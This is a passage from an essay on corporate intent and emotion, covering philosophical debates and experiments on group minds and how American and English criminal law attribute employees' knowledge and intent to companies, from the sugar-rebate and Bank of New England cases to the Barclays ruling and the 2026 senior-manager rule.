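People differ in how much feeling they attribute to companies. Senior executives saw more capacity for feeling in companies, as did people who read about Google in humanlike terms. Reuter mentions that Huebner and colleagues replicated Knobe and Prinz's basic result but found significant cultural differences, with students in Hong Kong distinguishing less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did. People also see more feeling in some organisations than in others, so results for profit-making companies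 may not hold for charities.

Later work has mostly kept the contrast between planning and feeling. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* explains why it could matter that a CEO gives a company feelings. People often want wrongdoers to suffer, and a company does not seem able to. Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* describes research in which people considered the average corporation about as similar to a person as an ant is.

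People seem to get angrier at a company when they think it can plan. PsyPost's *Why are some people less outraged by corporate misdeeds* describes a study in which people who favoured hierarchy between social groups thought companies were less capable of intention and planning, and judged corporate misconduct less harshly. The link may not be strong, since *Anti-Egalitarians Are Lenient Toward Corporate Misconduct* (2025) calls the evidence for the role of mind perception "mixed". It's also possible that people first decide how angry to be and then adjust their view of the company's mind.

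Knobe found an effect of this kind in an earlier and much-repeated experiment. A company chairman approves a profitable programme while saying he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the programme harms it, but few say he helped it intentionally if the programme helps. *The Group Knobe Effect* (2018) extends the finding to groups. This is a reason for caution about public opinion on corporate intent, because someone who says a company "intentionally" sold dangerous kettles may be blaming it for a foreseen harm without thinking the company aimed at it.

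### What the experiments can settle

Experiments like these are good evidence of what people mean. They suggest that people can distinguish a group's aims from its members' and will say that a group wants something without assuming it feels anything. This gives realists some support from ordinary language, which they would lack if nearly everyone thought "Acme wants a new image" was a joke or an abbreviation.

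Ordinary speakers may not always expect a human being to feel something either. Reuter describes a study that asked participants about injured soldiers who show no sign of pain during a battle and deny feeling any. Given two options, 70.2% said that such a soldier has pain but doesn't feel it, and the rest said that the soldier has no pain. If ordinary speakers can accept unfelt pain, which most philosophers regard as impossible, they should have little trouble accepting an unfelt want.

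None of this shows that companies really have wants. People could be wrong about companies, as many once were when they explained the weather by the moods of gods. The surveys are the strongest evidence if "wanting" is an everyday idea whose meaning depends on how people use it. If wanting is instead a natural process that scientists could investigate, as digestion is, the surveys are much weaker evidence, because people's opinions about such a process reveal little about how it works.

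### Guilt and the ability to be blamed

The case for requiring emotion is stronger when the subject is blame. Someone who has never felt guilt or sympathy may know that fraud is against the rules without grasping why it matters to the victim. People who blame someone also seem to want a response. A customer who is angry with the kettle company wants it to recognise what it did, and an apology from something that cannot care would be a poor substitute. Shoemaker (2019) describes a resulting tension in how people react to corporate wrongdoing. Companies seem responsible and blameworthy for harm, yet they do not seem proper targets for the angry blame that people think they deserve.

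But people who can't feel guilt can still have intentions. Psychopaths typically feel little guilt or sympathy, and philosophers disagree about how far to blame them, but a psychopath who plans a fraud still intends to commit it. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, notes that people don't hold small children morally to blame because blame requires an ability to reason morally. Yet a three-year-old can hide a broken cup on purpose. Like Rönnegard's demand for desires about desires, the emotional requirement therefore gives no reason to deny that a company intends things.

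The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that some companies can meet the requirement anyway. In their view, guilt contributes to moral agency because a guilty person recognises having done wrong, and this recognition moves them to apologise, repair the damage and behave differently. They think a company can have states that involve the same recognition and lead to the same actions, whether or not any feeling comes with them.

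Suppose an inquiry finds that the kettle company broke its own commitment to safety. In response, the company compensates the victims and changes how it tests switches, and managers keep referring to the finding when they plan new models. If the company would do all this even when staying silent would cost less, its response seems different from a public relations exercise. If it pays only because its lawyers expect to lose in court, any apology is a pretence, as a person's would be.

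One objection is that guilt hurts, so a painless substitute isn't guilt. Björnsson and Hess can accept this as a point about the word. They only need to show that blame depends on the ability to recognise wrongdoing and respond to it, not on pain. This won't satisfy people who think blame is partly a demand for remorse, and the experiments on punishment suggest that many people want wrongdoers to suffer. That desire may explain why fining a company feels inadequate, but it doesn't prove that a company can't be blameworthy.

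A harder problem is that the employees' own feelings may fully explain the company's response, as when the managers at the inquiry feel ashamed and press for compensation. Björnsson and Hess have a better case if the commitment to safety still determines the response when the people applying it are indifferent. Their argument also assumes that companies can have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. It extends this realist view from intention to blame, so it can't persuade someone who rejects the view.

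Rich makes the bolder claim that companies are "emotional entities" whose emotional states draw on those of various members. Companies have a narrower emotional range than human beings because they exist for particular purposes. This is Rich's main reply to critics of corporate moral agency, who often say that such agency requires a capacity for emotion and that companies have none. Rich also casts some doubt on whether morality depends on emotion as closely as these critics assume.

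This matters in criminal law because the excuse of duress depends on having acted out of fear. Rich argues that a company could plead duress in very limited circumstances. For example, a gang might threaten to burn down the kettle factory unless the firm ships a parcel for it. If the directors are terrified and the company ships the parcel because of their fear, it is at least understandable to say that the company acted out of fear.

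Rich builds corporate emotions from members' emotions, so the account is less helpful when nobody in the company feels anything relevant. For example, it would be difficult to find corporate guilt in a firm whose employees are all untroubled. A decision procedure could still give the firm an intention that no employee has, but on Rich's account the firm might feel nothing about it.

Hull (2023), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility*, avoids relying on emotion by arguing that companies have moral dispositions analogous to those of human beings, which make them capable of moral concern. A tendency to put safety before sales could be such a disposition. On this view, as on Björnsson and Hess's, whether a company can be blamed depends on how it works. But a firm that never developed any concern for its customers might then seem to have an excuse for mistreating them. Defenders would have to say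 that the firm has no excuse if it could have developed that concern, and explain how to tell whether it could have.

### Whether a company could be conscious

People in these debates tend to assume that companies are not conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has questioned this, arguing that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, so a brain produces experience because of how its matter is organised.

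Schwitzgebel asks materialists to imagine two intelligent alien species. One has a mind spread over detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. The other has insects in its head where we have neurons. If these aliens talked and behaved as intelligently as we do, it would seem prejudiced to say that they feel nothing merely because their parts are separate or are themselves alive. The United States also has a vast number of parts that exchange information, and it monitors itself, responds to threats and represents its own position in the world. A materialist who accepts that the aliens have feelings therefore needs a principled reason to deny that the United States does.

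One possible reason to deny that companies are conscious is that a conscious thing cannot have other conscious things as parts. That would exclude every company, but it looks like a rule made up for the purpose. A materialist could more plausibly say that brains have a kind of rapid, dense connection that countries lack. Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional on materialism, so readers who find it absurd can also treat it as a reason to doubt materialism.

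The argument would apply better to a multinational than to a firm with three workers, since it relies on size and complexity. We would also learn little from it about what a group's experience would be like. Conscious people are unaware of some of what goes on inside them, such as the work of the liver. Likewise, a conscious kettle company might be unaware of its plan to hide the faulty switch. A critic who thinks that wanting has to be conscious would then need evidence about whether the company was conscious of that plan, and nobody has suggested how to get it.

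## American law: one employee's intent, or many employees' knowledge added together

American federal courts usually look for an employee who had the state of mind that the offence requires, and then treat that state of mind as the company's. They do not require proof that the company itself was conscious of a plan, which no prosecutor could provide. When no single employee knew enough, some courts have added together what several employees knew, but they have been much more reluctant to combine employees' intentions.

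### Respondeat superior as a procedure

To convict a company under respondeat superior, a court has to take three steps:

1. It finds an employee or other agent who did the forbidden act with the required state of mind.
2. It checks that the employee was acting within the scope of the job. This covers the employee's general line of work, including things that outsiders would reasonably assume the employee had authority to do.
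3. It checks that the employee was acting at least partly to benefit the company.

Suppose a sales clerk at the kettle company knows that a switch is faulty but tells a hotel that it is sound, in order to win the hotel's business. The clerk has knowingly deceived the hotel, so the company has too. The clerk's junior rank doesn't matter, whereas the traditional English rule is based on the state of mind of the people who direct the company.

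Judge Richard Posner illustrates the third step with an example in the Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Incorporated* (2008). (The circuits are federal appeals courts, which rank just below the Supreme Court and do not bind one another.) An employee embezzles tens of millions of dollars and hides the theft, knowing that the company will overstate its assets to investors as a result. The company has not committed fraud, because the employee was not trying to further its goals. If the employee had supplied the same false figures to help the company, it would probably be liable, even if senior managers did not know the figures were wrong.

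### The sugar rebates

Respondeat superior was an established rule for deciding when employers had to pay damages. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to crimes that consist of purposely doing something a statute prohibits.

The railway's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers privately agreed to let a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, pay only 18 cents, because they feared the dealer would otherwise have its sugar sent by water. The shippers paid the full rate and later claimed the difference back. These rebates broke the Elkins Act of 1903, which Congress passed to make every customer pay the same published rate. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

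The railway argued that the fine punished its innocent shareholders. It also argued that neither the shareholders nor the board could lawfully authorise a crime, so the managers' crime could not be the railway's. Danley later objected, similarly, that under French's theory a company whose charter permits only lawful business could never break the law.

The Supreme Court dismissed the idea that companies cannot commit crimes as an "old and exploded doctrine". It quoted a treatise by the legal writer Joel Bishop, who argued that if a corporation can level mountains and lay railway tracks, "it can intend to do it". A corporation lays tracks only through its workers, so by the same reasoning, it intends to lay them only because somebody who works for it does. Bishop based the corporation's intent on that of its officers and agents.

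The Court relied more on practical considerations. Corporations carried on almost all interstate commerce, the railway itself profited from the rebates, and the government had been unable to enforce the ban effectively while it could punish only individuals. The Court therefore saw "every reason in public policy" to attribute the managers' knowledge and intent to the railway. It did not need a theory of corporate minds to reach this conclusion, and it accepted that a corporation cannot commit some crimes.

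### The purchasing agent who disobeyed

In the sugar case, the managers had authority to set rates, and nobody had told them not to give rebates. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), an employee disobeyed clear orders.

Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions. The association asked the hotels' suppliers to contribute one per cent of their sales to its hotel members, and the hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that did not pay. This was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main federal competition statute. One of the companies, Western International Hotels, appealed against its conviction. Its president testified that pressuring suppliers in this way was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant said they had twice told the purchasing agent to take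 no part in the boycott. The agent confirmed this, but admitted threatening a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business. He said he had acted out of anger and "personal pique" towards the supplier's representative.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. Owners press managers for profits, and managers pass the pressure on, so staff are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey competition law very seriously. The company also keeps the profits if they ignore it. The court therefore held that a company cannot escape liability by issuing instructions unless it also makes a serious effort to enforce them. It did not matter that the jury had acquitted the hotel's manager.

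The agent's motive makes it harder to meet the requirement that an employee act partly to benefit the company. But whatever he felt about the representative, he used the hotel's buying power to support a boycott that the hotel had joined.

*Hilton Hotels* is weaker authority on intent than on employees' disobedience. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that this Sherman Act offence requires no specific intent, and that courts more readily attribute an employee's act to a company when an offence requires none. For the court, it was enough that the hotels' agreement necessarily and directly restricted competition, whatever their ultimate aim. But together with the sugar case, the decision suggests that, in law, a company can intend what its leaders have forbidden. There must still be an employee who intended it, because otherwise the court would have no intent to attribute to the company.

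The rule can therefore deal with some of the kettle examples but not others. The directors who shipped a faulty batch against their own judgment intended to carry out the vote, so a court could attribute that intention to the company. The complaints system is a harder case because no current employee means to hide complaints, although the manager who set it up did, and was acting as part of the job. The rule cannot deal with the kettles that failed at the mountain hotel or the switches loosened by the thin carton, because nobody intended either result.

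### Too broad and too narrow

Critics have complained for more than a century that respondeat superior makes companies liable for too much. W. Robert Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, agrees but considers it worse that the rule also covers too little.

The rule is too broad because it lets courts convict a company whose managers did everything they could to stop a rogue employee, and even a company that was the only victim. Thomas cites a case in which a court upheld a company's fraud conviction although an employee had been embezzling from it. The decision is hard to reconcile with Posner's embezzler, and suggests that courts do not always take the benefit requirement seriously.

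The rule is too narrow because it requires one person to have committed the whole offence. It fails if different employees each supplied a different element, or if their contributions are so mixed together that nobody can tell whether any one of them committed every element. For example, twenty people might edit a kettle brochure until it becomes misleading, leaving no record of who knew that the final version was false. Thomas expects such problems to become more common as companies let algorithms make decisions.

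Thomas thinks these are the cases where people blame the organisation most. Companies exist to combine many people's work into something none of them could produce alone, so their typical wrongs will often be spread among many people too. Respondeat superior works best when one identifiable person misbehaves, which is when there is least reason to blame the company as well. Thomas suggests this helps explain why prosecutors charge so few companies, and why most of those are small. Prosecutors often depend on a large company to investigate itself, which gives them and the company's managers a shared interest in blaming junior staff.

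Of the two defects, covering too much is also the easier to correct, because prosecutors can decline to bring a case. Under the Justice Department's manual, for instance, they may consider the harm that prosecuting a company would do to society. But if the rule covers too little, they cannot properly charge a company with an offence that the rule does not reach.

This is a strong argument that the rule picks out corporate wrongdoing poorly, but a weaker argument that every case the rule misses should be a crime. Bhargava and Velasquez would say that when no employee is guilty, it may be that nobody is. When twenty people produce a false brochure, the company may have arranged their work so that nobody would notice the falsehood, or the employees may have made an honest mistake. Thomas needs some way other than public anger at the company to tell these cases apart.

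### Bank of New England and collective knowledge

When no single employee knew enough, some courts have added the employees' knowledge together. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987).

Federal law required banks to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within fifteen days. Wilfully failing to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to the same branch of the Bank of New England and handed a teller between two and four cheques. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but each time he received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

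The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew it had to report the withdrawals. The bank knew if any one employee had learned of the reporting requirement in the course of the job. It also knew if several employees each knew part of the requirement and the parts added up to the whole, because its knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees".

The jury could also find wilfulness if either an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank itself had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told the jury to assess indifference by looking at the bank's policies, its efforts to inform and check on its staff, and its response to warnings.

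The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction on knowledge allowed the jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts, so what a company knows about an operation is the total of what the people handling those parts know.

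The evidence hardly required such a rule. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that she knew from Murphy that the withdrawals were reportable. She also said that Murphy had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The bank had sent its branch managers and head tellers a memo about reporting multiple transactions, and an auditor had discussed the subject with both head tellers. If the jury believed this evidence, it could have found that at least one employee knew everything that mattered. But it acquitted Murphy, so it may have relied on the bank's indifference instead. We cannot tell from the verdict which basis it used.

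Indifference is also different from wanting. The First Circuit relied on earlier Supreme Court decisions under which disregard of a regulatory statute, and indifference to its requirements, could count as wilfulness. A bank could be wilful in that sense without aiming to break the law or hide anything.

### Adding up facts and drawing a conclusion

McDonough dealt with one teller at a time, so each teller could see the full amount. A case in which no employee saw the full amount would be harder for collective knowledge. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, Diamantis describes a customer who withdraws $5,500 from each of two tellers at different branches. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. Suppose both withdrawals take place on the same day and the rule requires the bank to count them together.

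The tellers do not know that they have served the same customer. Even if someone gave the bank credit for that fact, several steps would remain:

$5,500 + $5,500 = $11,000

$11,000 > $10,000

Therefore, the bank must file a report.

Nobody at the bank has taken these steps. Diamantis argues that courts confuse two versions of collective knowledge because they overlook the difference between having information and drawing a conclusion from it.

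| Rule | What the bank knows | Does it know that it must report? |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Only what some single employee knows | No |
| Collective knowledge as courts usually state it | All the facts that its employees separately know | No |
| Collective knowledge as courts apply it | Those facts and at least some of what follows from them | Yes |

The doctrine achieves very little if courts only add facts together, because the duty to report is a further fact. But if courts also include everything that follows logically from those facts, the bank knows an unlimited number of things, including many that no one could work out. No court would accept this, but a court that does not notice it is drawing conclusions for the bank has no principle for deciding where to stop.

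The same is true of individuals. Someone holding $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has enough information to work out whether they have five dollars, but most people have to add up the amounts before they know they have only $4.94. The kettle company is in the same position with the mountain hotel. Even if one file contained both what the technician knew about altitude and what the clerk knew about the order, somebody would still have to connect them.

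### Why the D.C. Circuit refused to pool knowledge

The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected collective knowledge in a civil case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling and releasing radioactive materials, under contracts that required it to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. The government alleged that SAIC had also been working for businesses with a stake in such recycling, and that one of its vice presidents was an officer of a trade association that lobbied on the subject. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages and penalties on anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money.

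The trial judge told the jurors to consider the employees' knowledge as if it were "combined into one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jurors could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. They found against SAIC, and the award under the Act was about $6.5 million.

The D.C. Circuit set that part of the judgment aside. The Act defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. The judge's instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC had acted knowingly even if jurors believed that no single employee knew, or was reckless in not knowing, about both the Commission's contract and the conflicting work, and that the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court quoted another appeals court's complaint that adding employees'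 knowledge together in this way proves guilt from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge".

The government had relied on *Bank of New England*, where the First Circuit worried that companies would escape liability by dividing up what they knew. The D.C. Circuit replied that the False Claims Act already deals with this, because the government may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness if a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false. The court said that the jury could have found SAIC reckless based on evidence about its "systems and structure".

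This approach seems better than pooling because it distinguishes a company that made a mistake from one that did something worse. One contractor may have a sensible procedure for finding conflicts that happens to miss one, while another may keep its departments apart so that no one will ever find any. Pooling would treat the two alike because both hold the same scattered facts. At Wells Fargo, where personnel staff, lawyers and auditors each saw part of the sales misconduct, the question would be why nobody had put the parts together.

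The D.C. Circuit also argued that *Bank of New England* did not go as far as the government claimed. On its reading, the First Circuit had combined employees' knowledge of facts, but proof of intent still depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That reading fits the evidence about Murphy but not all of the trial judge's instruction, which also allowed the jury to convict on the bank's indifference as an organisation. The decisions do not strictly conflict, because the First Circuit was applying a criminal statute and the D.C. Circuit a civil one, but they reflect different views about whether scattered information is enough for guilt.

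### Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness

Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, looks for a rule between no inferences and all of them. A court would consider two factors when employees separately hold the facts from which someone could have worked out the fact in question:

- **Effort:** how much it would have cost the company to set up and run a system that gathered the facts, drew the conclusion and brought it within an employee's reach.
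- **Obviousness:** how similar companies would have handled the same information, and in particular how common such systems are among them.

The cheaper and more common the system, the stronger the case for treating the company as knowing. A modern bank could easily program its computers to add up withdrawals from the same account. If most banks did this, a court would say the bank with the two tellers knew it had to report. The kettle company's case is less clear. It could have asked on its order form where the customer would use the kettle, but if no other manufacturer asked about altitude, a court might decide the company did not know its kettles would fail.

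The test is partly about incentives. Under respondeat superior, a company can be better off not investigating its own conduct, because an internal audit may give someone the knowledge that turns a lawful act into a crime. Diamantis also worries that a very broad rule would lead companies to waste money on compliance. He notes that JPMorgan already had three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents.

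One objection is that this test amounts to negligence, because asking what a company could have worked out at reasonable cost, and what its competitors would have done, is much like asking what a reasonable company would have known. The test is narrower than negligence in that it applies only when employees already have the underlying facts, so it would not cover a kettle maker that never tested its switches. But it still lets a court find that a company knew something no person was aware of, whereas the Model Penal Code defines knowledge in terms of awareness. A legislature that reserves a severe penalty for knowing offences might reasonably want a stricter test.

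Relying on industry practice also has a drawback. If every manufacturer kept its technicians and clerks apart, no manufacturer would look unusually ignorant. The effort factor could still count against them, but Diamantis would then have to say how much weight to give the availability of a cheap system that nobody uses.

Most federal appeals courts still follow the older rule, which treats knowledge like any other state of mind and requires that a single employee had all of it. Diamantis reports that few courts adopted collective knowledge in the thirty years after *Bank of New England*.

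### Why courts seldom pool intent

Courts that accept collective knowledge usually do not accept collective intent. The D.C. Circuit said in a case against Air France that employees' separate acts of negligence cannot "be combined to create a wrongful corporate intent". Later, in 2009, it doubted that a tobacco company's intent to defraud could be inferred from a mismatch between its public statements and its employees' combined knowledge.

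If one clerk knows that a kettle was made on Monday and another knows that all Monday's kettles are faulty, their combined knowledge shows that the kettle is faulty, which neither of them knew. Facts that are innocent separately can therefore be incriminating together. But if one clerk wants to finish the paperwork and the other wants to keep the customer happy, their aims do not add up to a wish to harm the customer. An aim has to be somebody's reason for acting, or at least has to guide what is done, and combining two unrelated aims does not produce a third that guides anything.

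Companies also have good reasons to collect information and pass it on, and sometimes a legal duty to do so. A bank that has to report large withdrawals must get its tellers' records to the people who file the reports. A court that pools the tellers' knowledge treats the bank as though it had passed that information on as required. Employees have no similar duty to combine their intentions.

None of this rules out a group intention that differs from its members' intentions. Pettit's three workers form one by voting on reasons under an agreed procedure, which does much more than add their wishes together. Posner also denies that "collective intent" is a contradiction in terms. He gives the example of judges who agree on a decision without agreeing on everything in the written opinion. But each judge intends the decision, so the example does not help show that a company could intend what nobody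 in it intended.

A 2016 case against the utility company PG&E may be an exception in practice. Diamantis quotes the lawyer Steve Solow, who described it as the first in decades to hold a corporation liable for a knowing and wilful offence on "a theory of collective intent". However, *Bank of New England* shows that a court may accept flagrant indifference as wilfulness, so a utility could be wilful without wanting any harm or even any breach of the rules.

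### Inferring fraud before anyone is named

Sometimes an employee did intend to deceive, but nobody outside the company knows which one. Investors who sue for securities fraud often have this problem, because they must describe the fraud in some detail before they can demand the company's documents. They must allege facts that support a "strong inference" of *scienter*, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

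The investors in the *Tellabs* case alleged that the company, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, had lied about its two most important products. Tellabs said its old switching system was "still going strong" and that customers were embracing the new one. According to the complaint, its largest customer had just halved its orders for the old system, and Tellabs was sending out tens of millions of dollars' worth of units that no one had requested. So many came back that it had to rent extra storage space. It shipped none of the new systems during the period in question.

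The Seventh Circuit considered whether this could have been an accident. Suppose a clerk overstates the company's earnings by mistake, and senior managers carelessly repeat the figure in public. The statement is false, but the company has not committed fraud. Posner wrote that combining the clerk's error with the managers' announcement would give the company "a state of mind that none of its employees had". He thought such an accident "exceedingly unlikely" at Tellabs, because senior managers would have known how its main products were selling. The court allowed the case to continue.

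Posner added that investors do not always have to name the people who invented the fraud. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, a court could infer that the company had lied, because a claim that dramatic would have needed approval from officials who knew enough to realise it was false.

The Second Circuit took a similar view a few months later in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc.* (2008). McGuireWoods' *Second Circuit Affirms Securities Fraud Plaintiff's Ability to Plead Corporate Scienter* (2008) quotes the court's test, which requires a strong inference that "someone whose intent could be imputed to the corporation" had the necessary state of mind. The pension fund had not met that test. The trial court, the Southern District of New York, later explained that the Second Circuit had ordered it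 to dismiss the complaint against the companies but to let the investors try again.

These decisions make it easier to bring a case when employees' contributions are hard to separate, one of the gaps Thomas identifies in criminal law. They still require that somebody had the guilty state of mind. If the kettle company announced that it had tested every switch when it had tested none, investors could ask a court to infer that someone there had lied, without the investors having to identify that person. They could not ask for that inference if the announcement began as a typing error that three departments had each failed to notice.

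## English law: from the directing mind to the senior manager

Unlike American courts, English criminal courts traditionally would not treat a junior clerk's lie as the company's lie. Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty state of mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" has it. Very few people have qualified, particularly in large companies. Parliament has since added a wider rule, which has covered every criminal offence since June 2026.

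### The company's mind in one person

The idea of a directing mind comes from a shipping case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), which Lord Reid discusses in the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A shipowning company wanted to show that damage had occurred without its "actual fault or privity" (knowledge). The fault lay with Mr Lennard, who managed the ship for the company. Viscount Haldane reasoned that if Lennard was the company's directing mind, his action was "the very action of the company itself". The company would have had to answer for an ordinary employee's action, but that action would not have counted as its own.

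In 1944 a court treated a managing director's part in a conspiracy as the company's own. In a 1957 civil case, Lord Justice Denning compared a company to a body, with directors and managers as its brain and other employees as its hands. The directors in that case met only once a year and left the business to managers, so the court treated the managers' intention as the company's, which meant that a company's directing mind could be someone other than a director.

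### The shop manager who was not Tesco

In September 1969 the supermarket chain Tesco advertised Radiant washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling below the usual price. When the specially marked packs ran out at its shop in Northwich, an assistant put out ordinary ones and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement. He failed to check the shelf, but wrote "all special offers O.K." in his records. A pensioner who could find only packs at 3s 11d paid the full price and complained. The magistrates fined Tesco £25 for giving a misleading indication of the price.

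The offence required no intent, but the statute provided a defence if Tesco could prove that another person was at fault and that Tesco itself had taken all reasonable precautions and "exercised all due diligence". Tesco had trained Clement and set up three levels of supervisors above him. Clement had not been diligent, so the court had to decide whether his failure was also Tesco's.

The House of Lords held that it was not, and quashed the conviction. Lord Reid said that the law gives a company its personality "by a fiction". A company has no mind or hands, so it has to act through living people. Someone who directs the company acts *as* the company rather than *for* it, and "his mind is the mind of the company". This normally includes the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers, as well as anyone to whom the board has given full discretion to run part of the business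 independently. Clement had to obey his superiors, so he was not one of these people.

Lord Reid's account is close to individualism. As with Hobbes's authorised representative, a human being does the thinking, and the law treats it as the company's. On this account, a company can have an aim that nearly all its employees lack, but at least one of them must have it.

Less than six weeks after the decision, an MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, complained about it in Parliament (Hansard, 1971). He said that when Parliament passed the statute, nobody had imagined that a large firm could escape liability by blaming one of its managers. The minister replied that he planned to do nothing.

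### Whose knowledge the rule is about

The Meridian case seemed to let courts treat more people's states of mind as the company's. The New Zealand Court of Appeal had held that Meridian knew about its shareholding because its chief investment officer, Mr Koo, was its directing mind. The Privy Council reached the same result without relying on that label. The statute was meant to make investors disclose large holdings, and a company could easily have avoided disclosure if only its board's knowledge counted. Whose state of mind counts therefore depends on the purpose of the rule the court is applying.

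Civil courts have sometimes been similarly flexible. In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings* (1994), a company received the proceeds of a fraud. Its chairman took no active part in running the business, but he had sole control of this transaction and knew where the money came from. The Court of Appeal treated his knowledge as the company's, although the board had never formally given him that control.

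Criminal courts have been more cautious. In a 2011 case against St Regis Paper, the Court of Appeal refused to attribute to the company the state of mind of the manager responsible for environmental duties. A few years later it confirmed that *Tesco* sets the normal test for crimes that require a state of mind, unless the statute creating the offence points to a different one.

### The chief executive who was not Barclays

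The High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018) shows how few people in a large bank might count as its directing mind. During the 2008 banking crisis, Barclays raised £4.4 billion and then £6.8 billion from investors, some of them Qatari, to avoid needing a government rescue. In the first fundraising, it told the public that the Qatari investors would receive a commission of 1.5%.

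The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that the Qataris had demanded 3.25% and that the bank had secretly paid them the difference. It said the bank had disguised this payment as a £42 million fee for "advisory services" under a one-page agreement that did not specify the services. A second agreement, for £280 million, allegedly served the same purpose in the later fundraising.

The SFO wanted to prosecute the bank as well as several executives, including its chief executive, John Varley. The executives denied dishonesty, and their trials ended without a conviction. For the ruling on the bank, Lord Justice Davis assumed that the allegations were true and had to decide whether the executives' dishonesty would then count as the bank's.

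He decided that it would not. The executives had authority to negotiate with the Qataris, but the board had reserved final approval, mainly to a finance committee. On the SFO's own case, the executives had deceived that committee. To be the bank's directing mind for these deals, they needed "entire autonomy to do the deal in question", which they did not have. It made no difference that they included the chief executive and the finance director.

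The SFO argued that the court should look at who was really in control, not at formal resolutions. Davis replied that the committee's power was real, because it could have stopped the fundraising. A conspiracy is complete as soon as people agree to commit the crime, so on the SFO's argument the bank would have been guilty even if the committee had become suspicious and stopped the fundraising. Davis called this conclusion "surely extraordinary".

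It is less extraordinary if we compare the bank with a person. Davis quotes an 1876 judgment under which someone who joins a conspiracy and then has second thoughts is still guilty. The committee's refusal might count as the bank's second thoughts. But the comparison works only if the executives' plan was the bank's plan in the first place, which was the point in dispute.

On the assumed facts, the chief executive and finance director intended a deception, but under the ruling their company did not. This is the reverse of a company wanting something that no employee wants. The ruling also means that a board can protect its company from conviction by keeping the final say, even if its managers then mislead it.

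### Gobert's criticism

The legal scholar James Gobert criticised this feature of the doctrine in 1994. Elise Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, quotes his remark that it "works best in cases where it is needed least". If the owner of a two-person kettle firm lies to a hotel, the firm has lied. But a prosecutor could charge the owner, so convicting the firm adds little. At a large manufacturer, the same lie might come from a sales manager who reports to a regional head. The company then escapes liability, even though it may be much harder to find out which individual was to blame.

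Lord Reid denied that *Tesco* favoured large businesses over small shopkeepers, reasoning that prosecutors could have charged Clement just as they could charge a shopkeeper. This shows that the law treated the two people alike, but not that it treated the two businesses alike, since a shopkeeper's company might have been convicted along with the shopkeeper.

Davis accepted that the criticism had some force, but replied that large companies have to delegate and that it would be wrong to assume they do so to avoid responsibility. That is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but Gobert's point holds even if every company delegates for good reasons. Davis's better argument is that criminal law is concerned with culpability. If managers deceived a board that honestly tried to prevent fraud, it is not obvious that the company deserves punishment as well as the managers.

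Bant adds that information about wrongdoing is often spread among many employees. Some processes, such as automated payments, may involve hardly any people. Counting more managers as the company would not help in these cases if none of them knew enough.

### The new rule

The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) set out options for reforming the doctrine without recommending any of them. One option was to extend the directing mind to include senior management. The Commission rejected American-style vicarious liability, according to Slaughter and May's *Adding to the patchwork rather than wholesale revolution*.

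Parliament adopted a rule based on senior managers in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, but it covered only listed economic crimes, such as fraud and false accounting. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced it with a rule that covers all offences. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the "actual or apparent scope" of his or her authority, the organisation is now also guilty of it. The rule applies to companies and partnerships, whether British or foreign.

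Under the Act, a senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in at least one of two activities:

- deciding how to run the organisation's activities as a whole, or a "substantial part" of them;
- running all or a substantial part of those activities in practice.

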